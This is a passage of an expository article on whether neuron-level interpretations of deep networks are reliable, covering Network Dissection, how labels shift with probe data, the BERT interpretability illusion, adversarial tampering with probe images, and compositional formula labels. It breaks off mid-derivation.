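# Whether neuron-level interpretations of deep networks are reliable

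## What does it mean to interpret a neuron, and what must the analyst choose?

Neuron-level interpretation means describing, in words a person can understand, what a single unit inside a trained neural network responds to. A deep neural network consists of layers of these units, each of which takes numbers from the layer before it, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes on a result. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training tunes the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes rules for recognising a horse or continuing a sentence. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind their systems' abilities, and that in almost all cases they do not understand them. To recover a little of that understanding, an analyst can find the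 inputs on which a unit's value is highest, see what they have in common, and give the unit a name such as "horse" or "song titles".

A neuron here is one scalar output inside the network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In the base version of BERT, a widely studied language model, the output of each layer block has 768 neurons, according to the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021). In image networks, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so one filter produces a grid of values, called its activation map. Most vision work treats the filter (or "channel") as the neuron, and many methods reduce the grid to a single number by taking its average or maximum. Some authors use the broader word "unit", which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines as any scalar function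 of the network's input. That definition also covers a weighted sum of neurons and a feature that a second network has extracted from a layer's activations.

People label neurons mostly because test scores tell them too little. A network can do well on a test set for bad reasons, and Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, argue that looking inside lets people search for flaws in a more open-ended way than standard evaluations allow. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies neuron labelling to networks that outline tumours in brain scans, to find out whether separate filters detect, for instance, swelling and dead tissue. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a possible failure in which a model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and the explanation attributes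 this to a neuron labelled "lung opacity". The neuron in fact responds to markings particular to one hospital, so a doctor who believes the label is arguably worse off than one who has no label.

Researchers are still building tools to label neurons. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes clusters of language-model neurons that affect the model's outputs, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes concepts for neurons in image networks and then checks them. A 2017 method already involved most of the basic decisions behind these tools.

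### Network Dissection, step by step

Before this was automated, people named units by eye, from the image patches that activated them most. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) say in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that they automated the job because naming by eye doesn't scale to very large networks. Their method first appeared in a shorter paper, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which treats each unit as if it were a crude detector for every concept on a long list and keeps the concept the unit detects best.

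1. Assemble images in which the concepts already have annotations. The group merged five existing collections into one, which they named Broden. Most of its annotations go down to the pixel, though textures and scenes apply to whole images, and every pixel also carries one of eleven colour names. Labels can overlap: a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The list covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, 1,197 concepts in all. (The categories in the paper's own table add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.)
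2. Run every image through the trained network and record the unit's activation map. This requires no further training.
3. Pool the unit's activations over all positions in all images and find the value T that only 0.5% of them exceed. This is the activation threshold.
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations by interpolating between its grid values, and mark every pixel at or above T. The marked pixels form the unit's mask, M(x), for image x.
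5. Compare the mask with the annotation mask L(x, c) of every concept c, using intersection over union (IoU):

   IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x, c)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x, c)|

The vertical bars count pixels, and both sums run over the images before the division, so each concept gets one score for the whole dataset. Images without the relevant kind of annotation are excluded, so an image without texture annotations does not count against "striped". The analyst then labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. Otherwise, the analyst treats it as uninterpretable.

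Suppose a unit is active on 50 pixels, of which 35 show a horse, 12 show grass and 3 show something else. Horses cover 80 pixels in the whole dataset and grass covers 400. For "horse", the intersection is 35 and the union is 50 + 80 − 35 = 95, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 35/95, or 0.37. For "grass", the intersection is 12 and the union is 50 + 400 − 12 = 438, so the IoU is 0.03. The unit gets the label "horse" because that concept has the higher IoU.

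The cut-off of 0.04 lets a unit count as a detector when the overlap is only one twenty-fifth of the union. It is this low partly because the activation threshold limits the IoU a unit can reach. The threshold makes the unit active on only about 0.5% of positions, so for a concept that covers 5% of positions, the IoU can be at most about 0.1, even if every active pixel falls inside the concept. In the example above, a unit active only on grass would still score just 50/400 = 0.125 for "grass".

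There is also some direct evidence that a unit with a low IoU can have a decent label. A follow-up study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), examined a unit labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09, in a network trained to classify scenes. A simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, whose images and classes did not overlap with the network's training set, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is respectable for a single unit in a network trained without object labels, although the unit still gets a fair number of cases wrong.

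The original work compared networks by counting how many distinct concepts had at least one detector in a layer, and used the count to rank architectures and training regimes. Different IoU cut-offs changed the counts but left the relative order stable, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered for that purpose. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, note that others have since used the method extensively to describe what particular neurons recognise. Stable rankings don't justify this use, because a comparison between two networks can still be sound when a few hundred labels are unreliable, whereas someone who wants to know about unit 150 needs that one label to be right.

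### Why single neurons at all?

A single neuron may not be the right thing to label. A layer with 256 units defines a space with 256 dimensions, and each neuron is one axis in it. Perhaps any direction in that space would yield a concept if somebody looked, in which case there is no special reason to label neurons rather than other directions.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation destroys no information, because a later layer can undo it, and the rotated network classifies equally well. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less under smaller rotations. So the neurons' axes line up with human concepts more than arbitrary directions do,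 at least in that layer and for the concepts in Broden.

This is good evidence that neurons are a reasonable place to look, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The procedure keeps only the top-ranked concept, and the authors acknowledge that one unit may detect several. Their examples include a unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated kinds of thing, and Sharkey and colleagues treat the frequency of such neurons as a reason to doubt that networks divide naturally into neurons. They add that highly activating examples often suggest a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, so the fact that an interpretation fits the top examples is only weak evidence for it.

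### The general form, and what it leaves to the analyst

Network Dissection is one instance of a pattern that Yan and colleagues write in a single line. Treat the neuron as a function f that turns an input into an activation. Treat a concept as a function c that turns an input into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the concept is present. Then

label = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

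Here D is the probe dataset, the inputs shown to the network to interpret it; C is the concept vocabulary; and sim is the matching score, which measures how well a concept fits the activations. "Argmax" means the c with the highest score. The analyst chooses everything on the right-hand side except f.

The probe dataset need not resemble the network's training data. Broden drew on existing annotated collections, while the networks under study had trained on ImageNet or on Places, a large collection of scenes. The vocabulary also limits the interpretation, because the procedure can only return concepts on its list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an ordinary concept missing from Broden will score badly. The activation threshold does not appear explicitly in the general formula because it is part of sim. Before computing IoU, the analyst must convert continuous activations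 into "active" or "not active". La Rosa and colleagues write the threshold as a separate quantity and report that changing it changes the explanations.

The analyst must also choose a score. Two simpler alternatives to IoU in the horse example are the share of active pixels that show a horse (35/50, or 70%) and the share of horse pixels on which the unit is active (35/80, or 44%). The first is unaffected by horse pixels the unit misses, and the second is unaffected by the unit's responses to anything else. Oikarinen and colleagues call the 70% figure recall and the 44% figure precision, while Yan and colleagues, the same three people, use the names the other way round. Both usages are correct, because the first treats the concept as predicting the neuron and the second treats the neuron as predicting the concept, but a reader comparing two papers has to check how each defines the terms.

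Any of these settings can change, even within one research group. When Bau's team returned to Network Dissection in 2020, they kept the name and the score but changed much of the rest.

| Choice | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe images | Broden | Held-out validation images |
| Vocabulary | 1,197 concepts | 1,825 concepts |
| Source of the concept masks | Existing annotations, with colours added automatically | A segmentation model's predictions |
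| Activation threshold | Top 0.5% | Top 1% |
| Matching score | IoU | IoU |
| Cut-off for reporting a match | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The masks marking where a concept is present came from an annotated dataset in 2017 and from another neural network's predictions in 2020. Using predictions allows far more images but introduces that network's errors. Oikarinen and colleagues, who reviewed 19 earlier studies of how to evaluate neuron explanations, treat the source of the concept labels as a separate choice. They also treat granularity as a choice, meaning whether the analyst compares activations pixel by pixel, word by word, or only for whole inputs.

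A fifth choice, which arises when the description is free text, is who or what writes it. In the early vision work that Network Dissection used as its baseline, three people looked at the top patches for a unit, and each wrote a short phrase and rated their confidence in it. The official description was the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence rating if they disagreed. Now the writer is often a captioning model or a large language model. Free-text descriptions aren't restricted to a fixed vocabulary, but they are still limited by what the writer tends to notice. Sharkey and colleagues worry that human interpreters may project familiar ideas onto a network that is using unfamiliar ones.

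### What "reliable" can mean

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) criticizes most automated tools for writing a description once, without systematically checking whether it predicts anything, is robust, or has a causal link to what the model does. Someone who calls a label reliable might mean that it passes any one of these three separate checks, or that readers agree on it.

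A label is faithful if it matches what the neuron responds to in general, not just on the inputs used to choose the label. Yan and colleagues define this as the chosen concept having a high similarity to the neuron over the whole distribution of possible inputs, of which the probe dataset is a sample. By this definition, the label for the hospital-markings neuron is unfaithful, however well it scores on the probe scans.

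A label is stable if the same procedure returns it again when the probe data change. An analyst can check this by randomly redrawing the probe dataset many times, rerunning the procedure each time, and counting how often it returns each concept. A stable label can still be unfaithful. In the X-ray case, suppose nearly all the scans with opacities in the probe data come from the one hospital and carry its markings. The procedure will keep returning "lung opacity" however often the analyst redraws from that pool, and the label will still be wrong. Conversely, if the vocabulary holds both "horse" and "pony" and they fit about equally well, the label may change from draw to draw even though either word is roughly right.

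Agreement between readers means that different people, or different methods, describe the same neuron alike. Bau and colleagues tested this with paid raters, who saw 15 highly activating patches per unit and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had already found interpretable, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the disagreements look harmless. The algorithm returned "crosswalk" where a person wrote "horizontal lines", and "chequered" where people saw "windows", and none of these labels is obviously wrong for the patches.

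But the raters saw only patches on which the unit was highly active. They could not tell if the unit stayed inactive on many other crosswalks, so a phrase can win every vote and still be a poor guide to when the neuron is active.

Finally, a label that describes what activates a neuron may or may not indicate how the neuron affects the network's behaviour. The usual way to find out is ablation, which means fixing the neuron's output, typically at zero, and seeing what changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did this to a unit selective for beds in a version of AlexNet that sorts images into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms dropped by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%. The label did predict something about the network's behaviour, but the effect is clear only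 in the accuracy on classes related to beds.

A neuron can closely match a concept such as "horse" even if the network can do without it. Räuker and colleagues call such dispensable neurons "frivolous." A wrong label can also pass a test that removes the neuron and checks how the output changes. If an analyst labels a neuron "lung opacity" when it actually responds to hospital markings, removing it may well make the model predict pneumonia less often, just as the analyst would expect.

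## Does the label change when the probe data change?

A neuron can get a completely different label when the analyst uses different probe inputs, and whether larger samples make this less likely depends on how the two sets differ. Suppose an analyst labels a neuron using 10,000 street photographs from a city archive. If she repeats the process with another 10,000 drawn at random from the same archive, any change in the label is due to chance, and larger samples will make such changes rarer. If she switches to photographs of farms, larger samples won't help, because the neuron may respond to one thing in streets and another on farms.

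Yan and colleagues treat the probe inputs as independent draws from a single distribution, so an error bound that rests on this assumption applies only to new draws from that same distribution. It doesn't cover the best-known experiments on probe data, which change the distribution.

### One network and two photo collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet18 (a common convolutional design) that classifies photographs into the 365 scene types in Places365. The first run used probe images from ADE20k (19,733 images), and the second used images from Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden and have annotations for objects and their parts.

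In the network's penultimate layer, 123 neurons passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both collections. About half of them received very different labels; the number is 60 in the paper's main text and 69 in its appendix. The authors show ten examples and regard the two labels as the same or similar for the first five neurons and wildly different for the other five.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU of ADE20k label | IoU of Pascal label |
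|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted-plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 181 | plant | potted-plant | 0.068 | 0.140 |
| 318 | computer | tv | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool-table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
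| 446 | pool-table | tv | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Whether two labels are "similar" or "different" is a matter of judgement, and not every decision is obvious. The authors count "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but "sea" and "boat" as radically different, and likewise "car" and "bus". A more lenient reader would put the share of radically different labels below half. On the other hand, the 123 neurons are only those that passed the cut-off with both collections. A neuron that looked interpretable with only one collection is left out, although its label is hardly stable.

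The group found the same dependence in concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space. An analyst finds one by training a simple classifier to separate images that contain a concept from images that don't. The group did this for 32 fairly common concepts, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and compared each concept's two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only 0.078 according to the paper's text, or 0.087 according to a table. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and "rock" scored −0.024. The classifiers worked well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, where guessing gives 50%.

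The two "rock" directions both pick out rocks but have almost nothing in common, so the direction an analyst labels "rock" depends heavily on the probe photographs. The difference doesn't prove that the network represents rocks in two unrelated ways, because many different directions in a 512-dimensional layer can separate the same images.

The researchers suspect that the collections' different contents are the cause. Dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. They also mention chairs, but those rates are close (13.5% against 16.7%). Pascal's bedroom scenes tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20k's show the whole room. When the researchers used a simpler method to explain the network's "corn-field" predictions, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal and absent with ADE20k. Someone who had only the Pascal result might conclude that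 the network uses dogs to recognise corn fields.

Network Dissection makes this worse because it recomputes the activation threshold for every probe dataset. If a neuron responds strongly to horses and the dataset contains hardly any, 0.5% of positions will still count as active, and the procedure will look for a concept that fits whatever is at those positions.

### Perhaps the neuron responds to both concepts

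Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, do not explain the changes in label. Neuron 239, for example, might respond to both horses and pool tables, with each collection bringing out one of the two. To test this explanation, they scored each of the 69 neurons for both of its labels on both collections. With ADE20k, neuron 239 scored 0.069 for "pool-table" and 0.011 for "horse". With Pascal, it scored 0.171 for "horse" and 0.0 for "pool-table". Only 7 of the 69 neurons had a rival label that scored above 0.04.

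I would expect the true number to be higher than 7, though the scores can't settle it.

 

It is very hard for a rare concept to pass the cut-off. Since the neuron is active on 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers 0.01% of positions can reach an IoU of at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, even if the neuron is active on every one of them. A concept has to cover at least 0.02% of positions to be able to pass. If Pascal contains very few pool tables, a score of 0.0 there is weak evidence that the neuron does not respond to them.

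The two collections also seem to use different words. Of the 69 neurons, 18 have the Pascal label "bus", "train" or "airplane", and all 18 score 0.0 for that word on ADE20k. Elsewhere in the same results, neurons get the ADE20k labels "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane", so the zeros may mean only that ADE20k's annotators used another name. The score for that other name can't have been higher than the winning label's, but the winning label scored above 0.04 for most of these neurons, so the other name might have too.

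Polysemantic neurons may well explain more of the disagreement than the paper suggests, but the labels would still be unreliable. If neuron 239 does respond to both horses and pool tables, each run found only half of the right description, with no sign that anything was missing.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem with text. They passed 624,712 sentences through BERT from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a marker before each sentence, and they used the marker's final-layer vector to represent the sentence. Each of the vector's 768 coordinates counts as a neuron, and for a given neuron they read the ten sentences with the highest values.

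The top sentences for neuron 221 differed across three datasets, although the network was the same. On the Quora questions, they included several asking for the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". An analyst who used only this dataset would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles". On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. On the novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket.

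To find out how common this was, the group had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top sentences or a random selection. Some of the top sentences were selected using random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of all 768 coordinates, rather than single neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | Annotators disagreed |
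|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Randomly drawn sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators clearly found patterns more often in the top sentences than in random ones, so the patterns are not all imaginary. But they found them about as often for random directions as for neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals on these counts are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The study could therefore have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

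This contrasts with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, where mixing the neurons cut the number of distinct concepts by 80%. The measures differ, since the AlexNet experiment counted matches with annotated images and the BERT experiment had people judge whether ten sentences had something in common. Still, a convincing group of top sentences gives little reason to think that a neuron in BERT's final layer is special.

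Across the four corpora, the group counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging patterns that meant the same thing. This average may be based on fewer neurons than the 25 annotated items. The neuron counts for the separate corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, so each item appears to be a set of ten sentences from one corpus, and the number of neurons seen on several corpora is probably below 25.

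### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one region need not resemble those furthest along it in another.

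That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. For this, the authors distinguish three ways in which a concept might appear in the space:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction from any starting point would lead to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
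- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

A label such as "song titles" implies a global concept, meaning that higher activation goes with more of the concept in any text. The group looked for such concepts using individual words as stand-ins. They took 915 word tokens that were reasonably frequent in all four corpora, divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora. That is still more than the 0.5% or so expected if the corpora were independent (the product of their separate rates), so there do seem to be some global directions.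 The tokens with the most steady trends were quotation marks and very common words such as "can", "is" and "was", none of which identifies a concept as specific as "song titles".

Local clusters of sentences can produce a convincing pattern that the neuron does not encode. If one sentence about song lyrics lies far along some direction, its neighbours probably do too, and the top ten will be full of song lyrics. To test this, the group compared the distances between top sentences with the distances between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. Directions that annotators found meaningful had an average score of 0.026, against 0.010 for meaningless ones (p = 0.0004). The difference is evidence that clustering produces patterns, but because both scores are close to zero, it is weaker evidence for the group's claim that the patterns arise primarily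 from clustering.

A few unusual sentences also recur among the top sentences for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top places. Outliers alone don't explain the illusion, because it persisted when the group removed this 1%, and even when they removed 10%.

The remaining cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions and another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, which suggests that some patterns came more from the annotator than from the sentences.

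Oikarinen and colleagues agree that analysts should confirm a description on several datasets, but they suspect that the labels in the BERT study changed partly because the study looked only at highly activating sentences. If so, "song titles" might have failed on the Quora corpus alone if someone had checked whether neuron 221 was also active on the many other questions about songs. This is plausible and fits with the clusters, since a cluster at the edge of the space can fill the top ten while most sentences on the same subject lie elsewhere. The choice of corpus would still matter, because a description can fit one corpus at every level of activation and fail on another.

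### Noise and tampering

Labels can change even when the probe images come from the same collection. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to probe images whose pixel values were on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, which uses a captioning network to write a short description of the image regions that most activate a neuron.

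Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, too faint to see, to the probe images changed up to 28% of explanations. The highest rate was for MILAN in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a network for classifying scenes. Network Dissection's labels changed much less often, with about 6% changing in the same layer and none in a layer near the middle of the network. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the images still looked unchanged, but 42% of MILAN's labels and 18% of Network Dissection's changed in the last layer.

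Part of the gap may come from how the group counted changes. A Network Dissection label counts as changed if the word differs. MILAN produces free text, so the group scored the similarity of the old and new descriptions automatically and counted a score of 0.642 or less as a change. They chose this cut-off by judging 500 pairs by hand and finding the score at which false alarms and misses were equally common. Some harmless rewordings therefore count as changes. In one of their examples, "plants" became "green grass", and the pair scored 0.49.

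Deliberate tampering is far more effective than random noise. For each image it alters, the group's algorithm looks for a small change δ to the pixels that minimises

A_old(x + δ) − A_new(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

Here x is the image, A_old is the neuron's average activation on the pixels that show its current concept, and A_new is its average activation on the pixels that show a concept the attacker wants instead. With ε at 4/255, altering fewer than 10% of the images changed 96% of the Network Dissection labels in VGG16's last convolutional layer, and 99% in the last block of a ResNet50. Giving a neuron a particular new label is harder, but it still worked for 49% of neurons in the VGG16 layer. In one case, altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed". Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than labels for objects,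 parts, scenes and materials.

The tampering results describe a worst case, because nobody makes such changes by accident. They matter when whoever supplies the probe data has something to hide. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to particular skin colours and must rely on the developer's images. The random-noise results are a better guide to ordinary use, and the noise did modest damage to Network Dissection's labels.

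### Why small changes are enough

A neuron's label changes if the runner-up concept outscores the original winner on the new probe data. The gap between the two can be tiny, so a small shift in scores can change the label. In the experiment with two photo collections, neuron 383 scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain" on ADE20k, a gap of 0.005. On Pascal, it scored 0.079 for "curtain" and only 0.010 for "bed".

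Most of the probe data also do not directly affect the result. Network Dissection treats a neuron as active on 0.5% of positions, and methods that write free-text descriptions usually use only a handful of the inputs that activate the neuron most. Replacing a few of those inputs can completely change the evidence, even if the rest of the dataset stays the same. Most concepts in Broden appear in fewer than 5% of the images, so an attacker can leave more than 90% of the images unchanged.

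An attacker who tampers with the probe images can shift a neuron's activation a lot while changing each pixel very little, because an image has many thousands of pixels and all the changes can push the activation the same way. Deeper layers were generally easier to manipulate, presumably because small shifts build up over more layers.

This can happen even when the arithmetic is correct. After the tampering, the "bus" neuron is more active on beds in the altered images, so "bed" is the correct label for the neuron on those images. The mistake is to assume that the label holds for images in general.

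### Choosing better probe data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they kept the network's features fixed, reset its last layer, and retrained that layer on the probe images to copy the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. It matched on 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe images came from the same collection as its training images. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation from the same images could capture. Some of the shortfall may reflect the small size of the collections, since 10,103 images are not many for learning 365 classes.

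For a long time, this advice was hard to follow because Network Dissection needs images with concept annotations, which few training sets have. Newer methods don't need these annotations. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses one called CLIP-Dissect, in which a separate model trained on images and text scores how well each concept fits each image. CLIP-Dissect works with any unlabelled images and a list of words, so an analyst can use the training images themselves.

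But probe data that resemble the training data contain the same coincidences. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons in the pictures. More pictures of the same kind will not separate the two. The analyst needs pictures of cartons without cats and cats without cartons, which may be rare in the training data. The hospital-markings neuron poses the same problem. When two things usually occur together, training-like data are a poor guide to which one the neuron responds to, even though they are a good guide to what it does in familiar conditions.

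Because language models are trained on text about almost everything, the corresponding advice for them is to use a diverse corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took their prompts from The Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and argue that this may protect their results from the BERT illusion. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they tallied drew on at least two parts of The Pile, and 46 drew on three or more. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

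The BERT results suggest that this is a serious risk. Over all neurons and all pairs of corpora, the activation ranges of the two top-ten lists overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the remaining 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other. In those cases, an analyst who pooled the two corpora and took the ten highest sentences would have drawn all ten from one corpus. The description would have looked consistent because the list excluded the contrary evidence from the other corpus. It is safer to keep the corpora separate and check whether the same description fits each.

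Even a very broad corpus activates a neuron over only part of its range. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adjusted artificial inputs step by step to activate each of 924 BERT neurons as strongly as possible. The average activation was 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most activating real word. They conclude that explanations based on words may not be faithful. But the artificial inputs lay far from any real word, and no text would produce them, so a description that holds for all text would be good enough for most purposes. The comparison also used single words, and whole sentences might activate the neurons more.

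Neo and colleagues also suggest that the labels of some neurons may not depend on the probe data. They study "next-token" neurons, whose output weights closely match the model's internal vector for one token, so that activating the neuron makes the model more likely to produce that token next. They identify these neurons from the weights alone, so a label such as "predicts *number*" can't change when the probe data do.

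The exemption covers what the neuron promotes, not what activates it. In GPT-2 Large, the group found that one component of the model activated the "number" neuron in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", while another activated it for phone and passport numbers. An analyst studying music journalism might well describe this neuron's inputs as chart positions, while one studying official forms might describe them as identification numbers. The group did not compare descriptions across separate corpora, so it remains a reasonable guess that the illusion does not affect these neurons.

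### Newer models

Published repeats of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still relies on the 2021 BERT study for the point about top sentences. In the closest recent work, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose activity predicts that the model will give a false answer. Their classifier, trained to use as few neurons as possible, selected between 4 and 10 out of 348,160, depending on the dataset.

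When the group redrew the training examples from the same dataset, the average overlap (IoU) between the sets of selected neurons was 0.69 for biomedical questions, 0.47 for trivia and 0.45 for web questions. When they changed the dataset, the overlap fell to 0.29 between trivia and biomedical questions, 0.08 between trivia and web questions, and zero between biomedical and web questions. An overlap of 0.29 corresponds to four shared neurons, still far more than expected by chance from such a large pool.

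This experiment is only indirect evidence about labels, because it measures which neurons get the name "hallucination neuron", not which name a given neuron gets. Some of the turnover may also be harmless. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined, 19 correlated more strongly than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out, and a slightly different sample could easily lead the classifier to select that neuron instead. Correlated neurons can explain why redrawing the sample changes the selection, but in every comparison the selections overlapped less between datasets than between redraws.

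## Does the label depend on the list of concepts on offer?

An analyst can change a neuron's label by deleting one word from the concept vocabulary, even though the network stays the same. The procedure picks the highest-scoring concept, so it always assigns a label, even when the right concept isn't on the list.

In the earlier example, the unit was active on 50 pixels, 35 of them showing a horse, and "horse" had the highest IoU, 0.37. If the analyst removes "horse" from the list, the best remaining concept is "grass", with an IoU of 0.03. This is below the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit now counts as "uninterpretable".

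But suppose the list also contains "saddle", which covers 20 pixels, and the unit is active on 10 of them. With "horse" removed, "saddle" has the highest IoU, at 10/60, or 0.17, which is four times the cut-off. The analyst would probably report a saddle detector, although most of the horse pixels that activate the unit show no saddle. This is worse than getting no label, because the analyst can't tell from the score that a better concept is missing.

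### Formulas instead of single words

An easy way to lengthen the list is to combine the concepts already on it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) does this with the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. A computer can work out the mask for a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" pixel by pixel from the masks of its three concepts. The rest of the method works as in Network Dissection, with formulas in place of single concepts.

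There are far too many formulas to try them all. With about 1,200 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are roughly 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with every concept on the list, using each operator, and score the results.
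3. Keep the ten best formulas, extend them in the same way, and stop at the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some formulas are clearly better descriptions than the single concepts. Network Dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17. It includes baseball fields, tennis courts and a volleyball court and excludes football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

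Sometimes the list lacks the right concept. Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that one neuron detects vertical rails, but Broden has no annotations for vertical rails, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88, 28 had formulas whose words have no obvious connection, like the one for rails. Someone who read only the formulas would probably have called these 28 neurons polysemantic too, raising the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%.

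### Why longer formulas score higher

A higher IoU is only weak evidence that a longer formula is a better description. Every formula of up to three concepts is still allowed when the limit is ten, so raising the limit can't lower the best available score.

It also takes surprisingly little for an extra concept to help. Let I be the intersection and U the union for the current formula. Joining another concept with OR brings in a active pixels that the formula had missed, and b inactive pixels that it had rightly left out. The new score is

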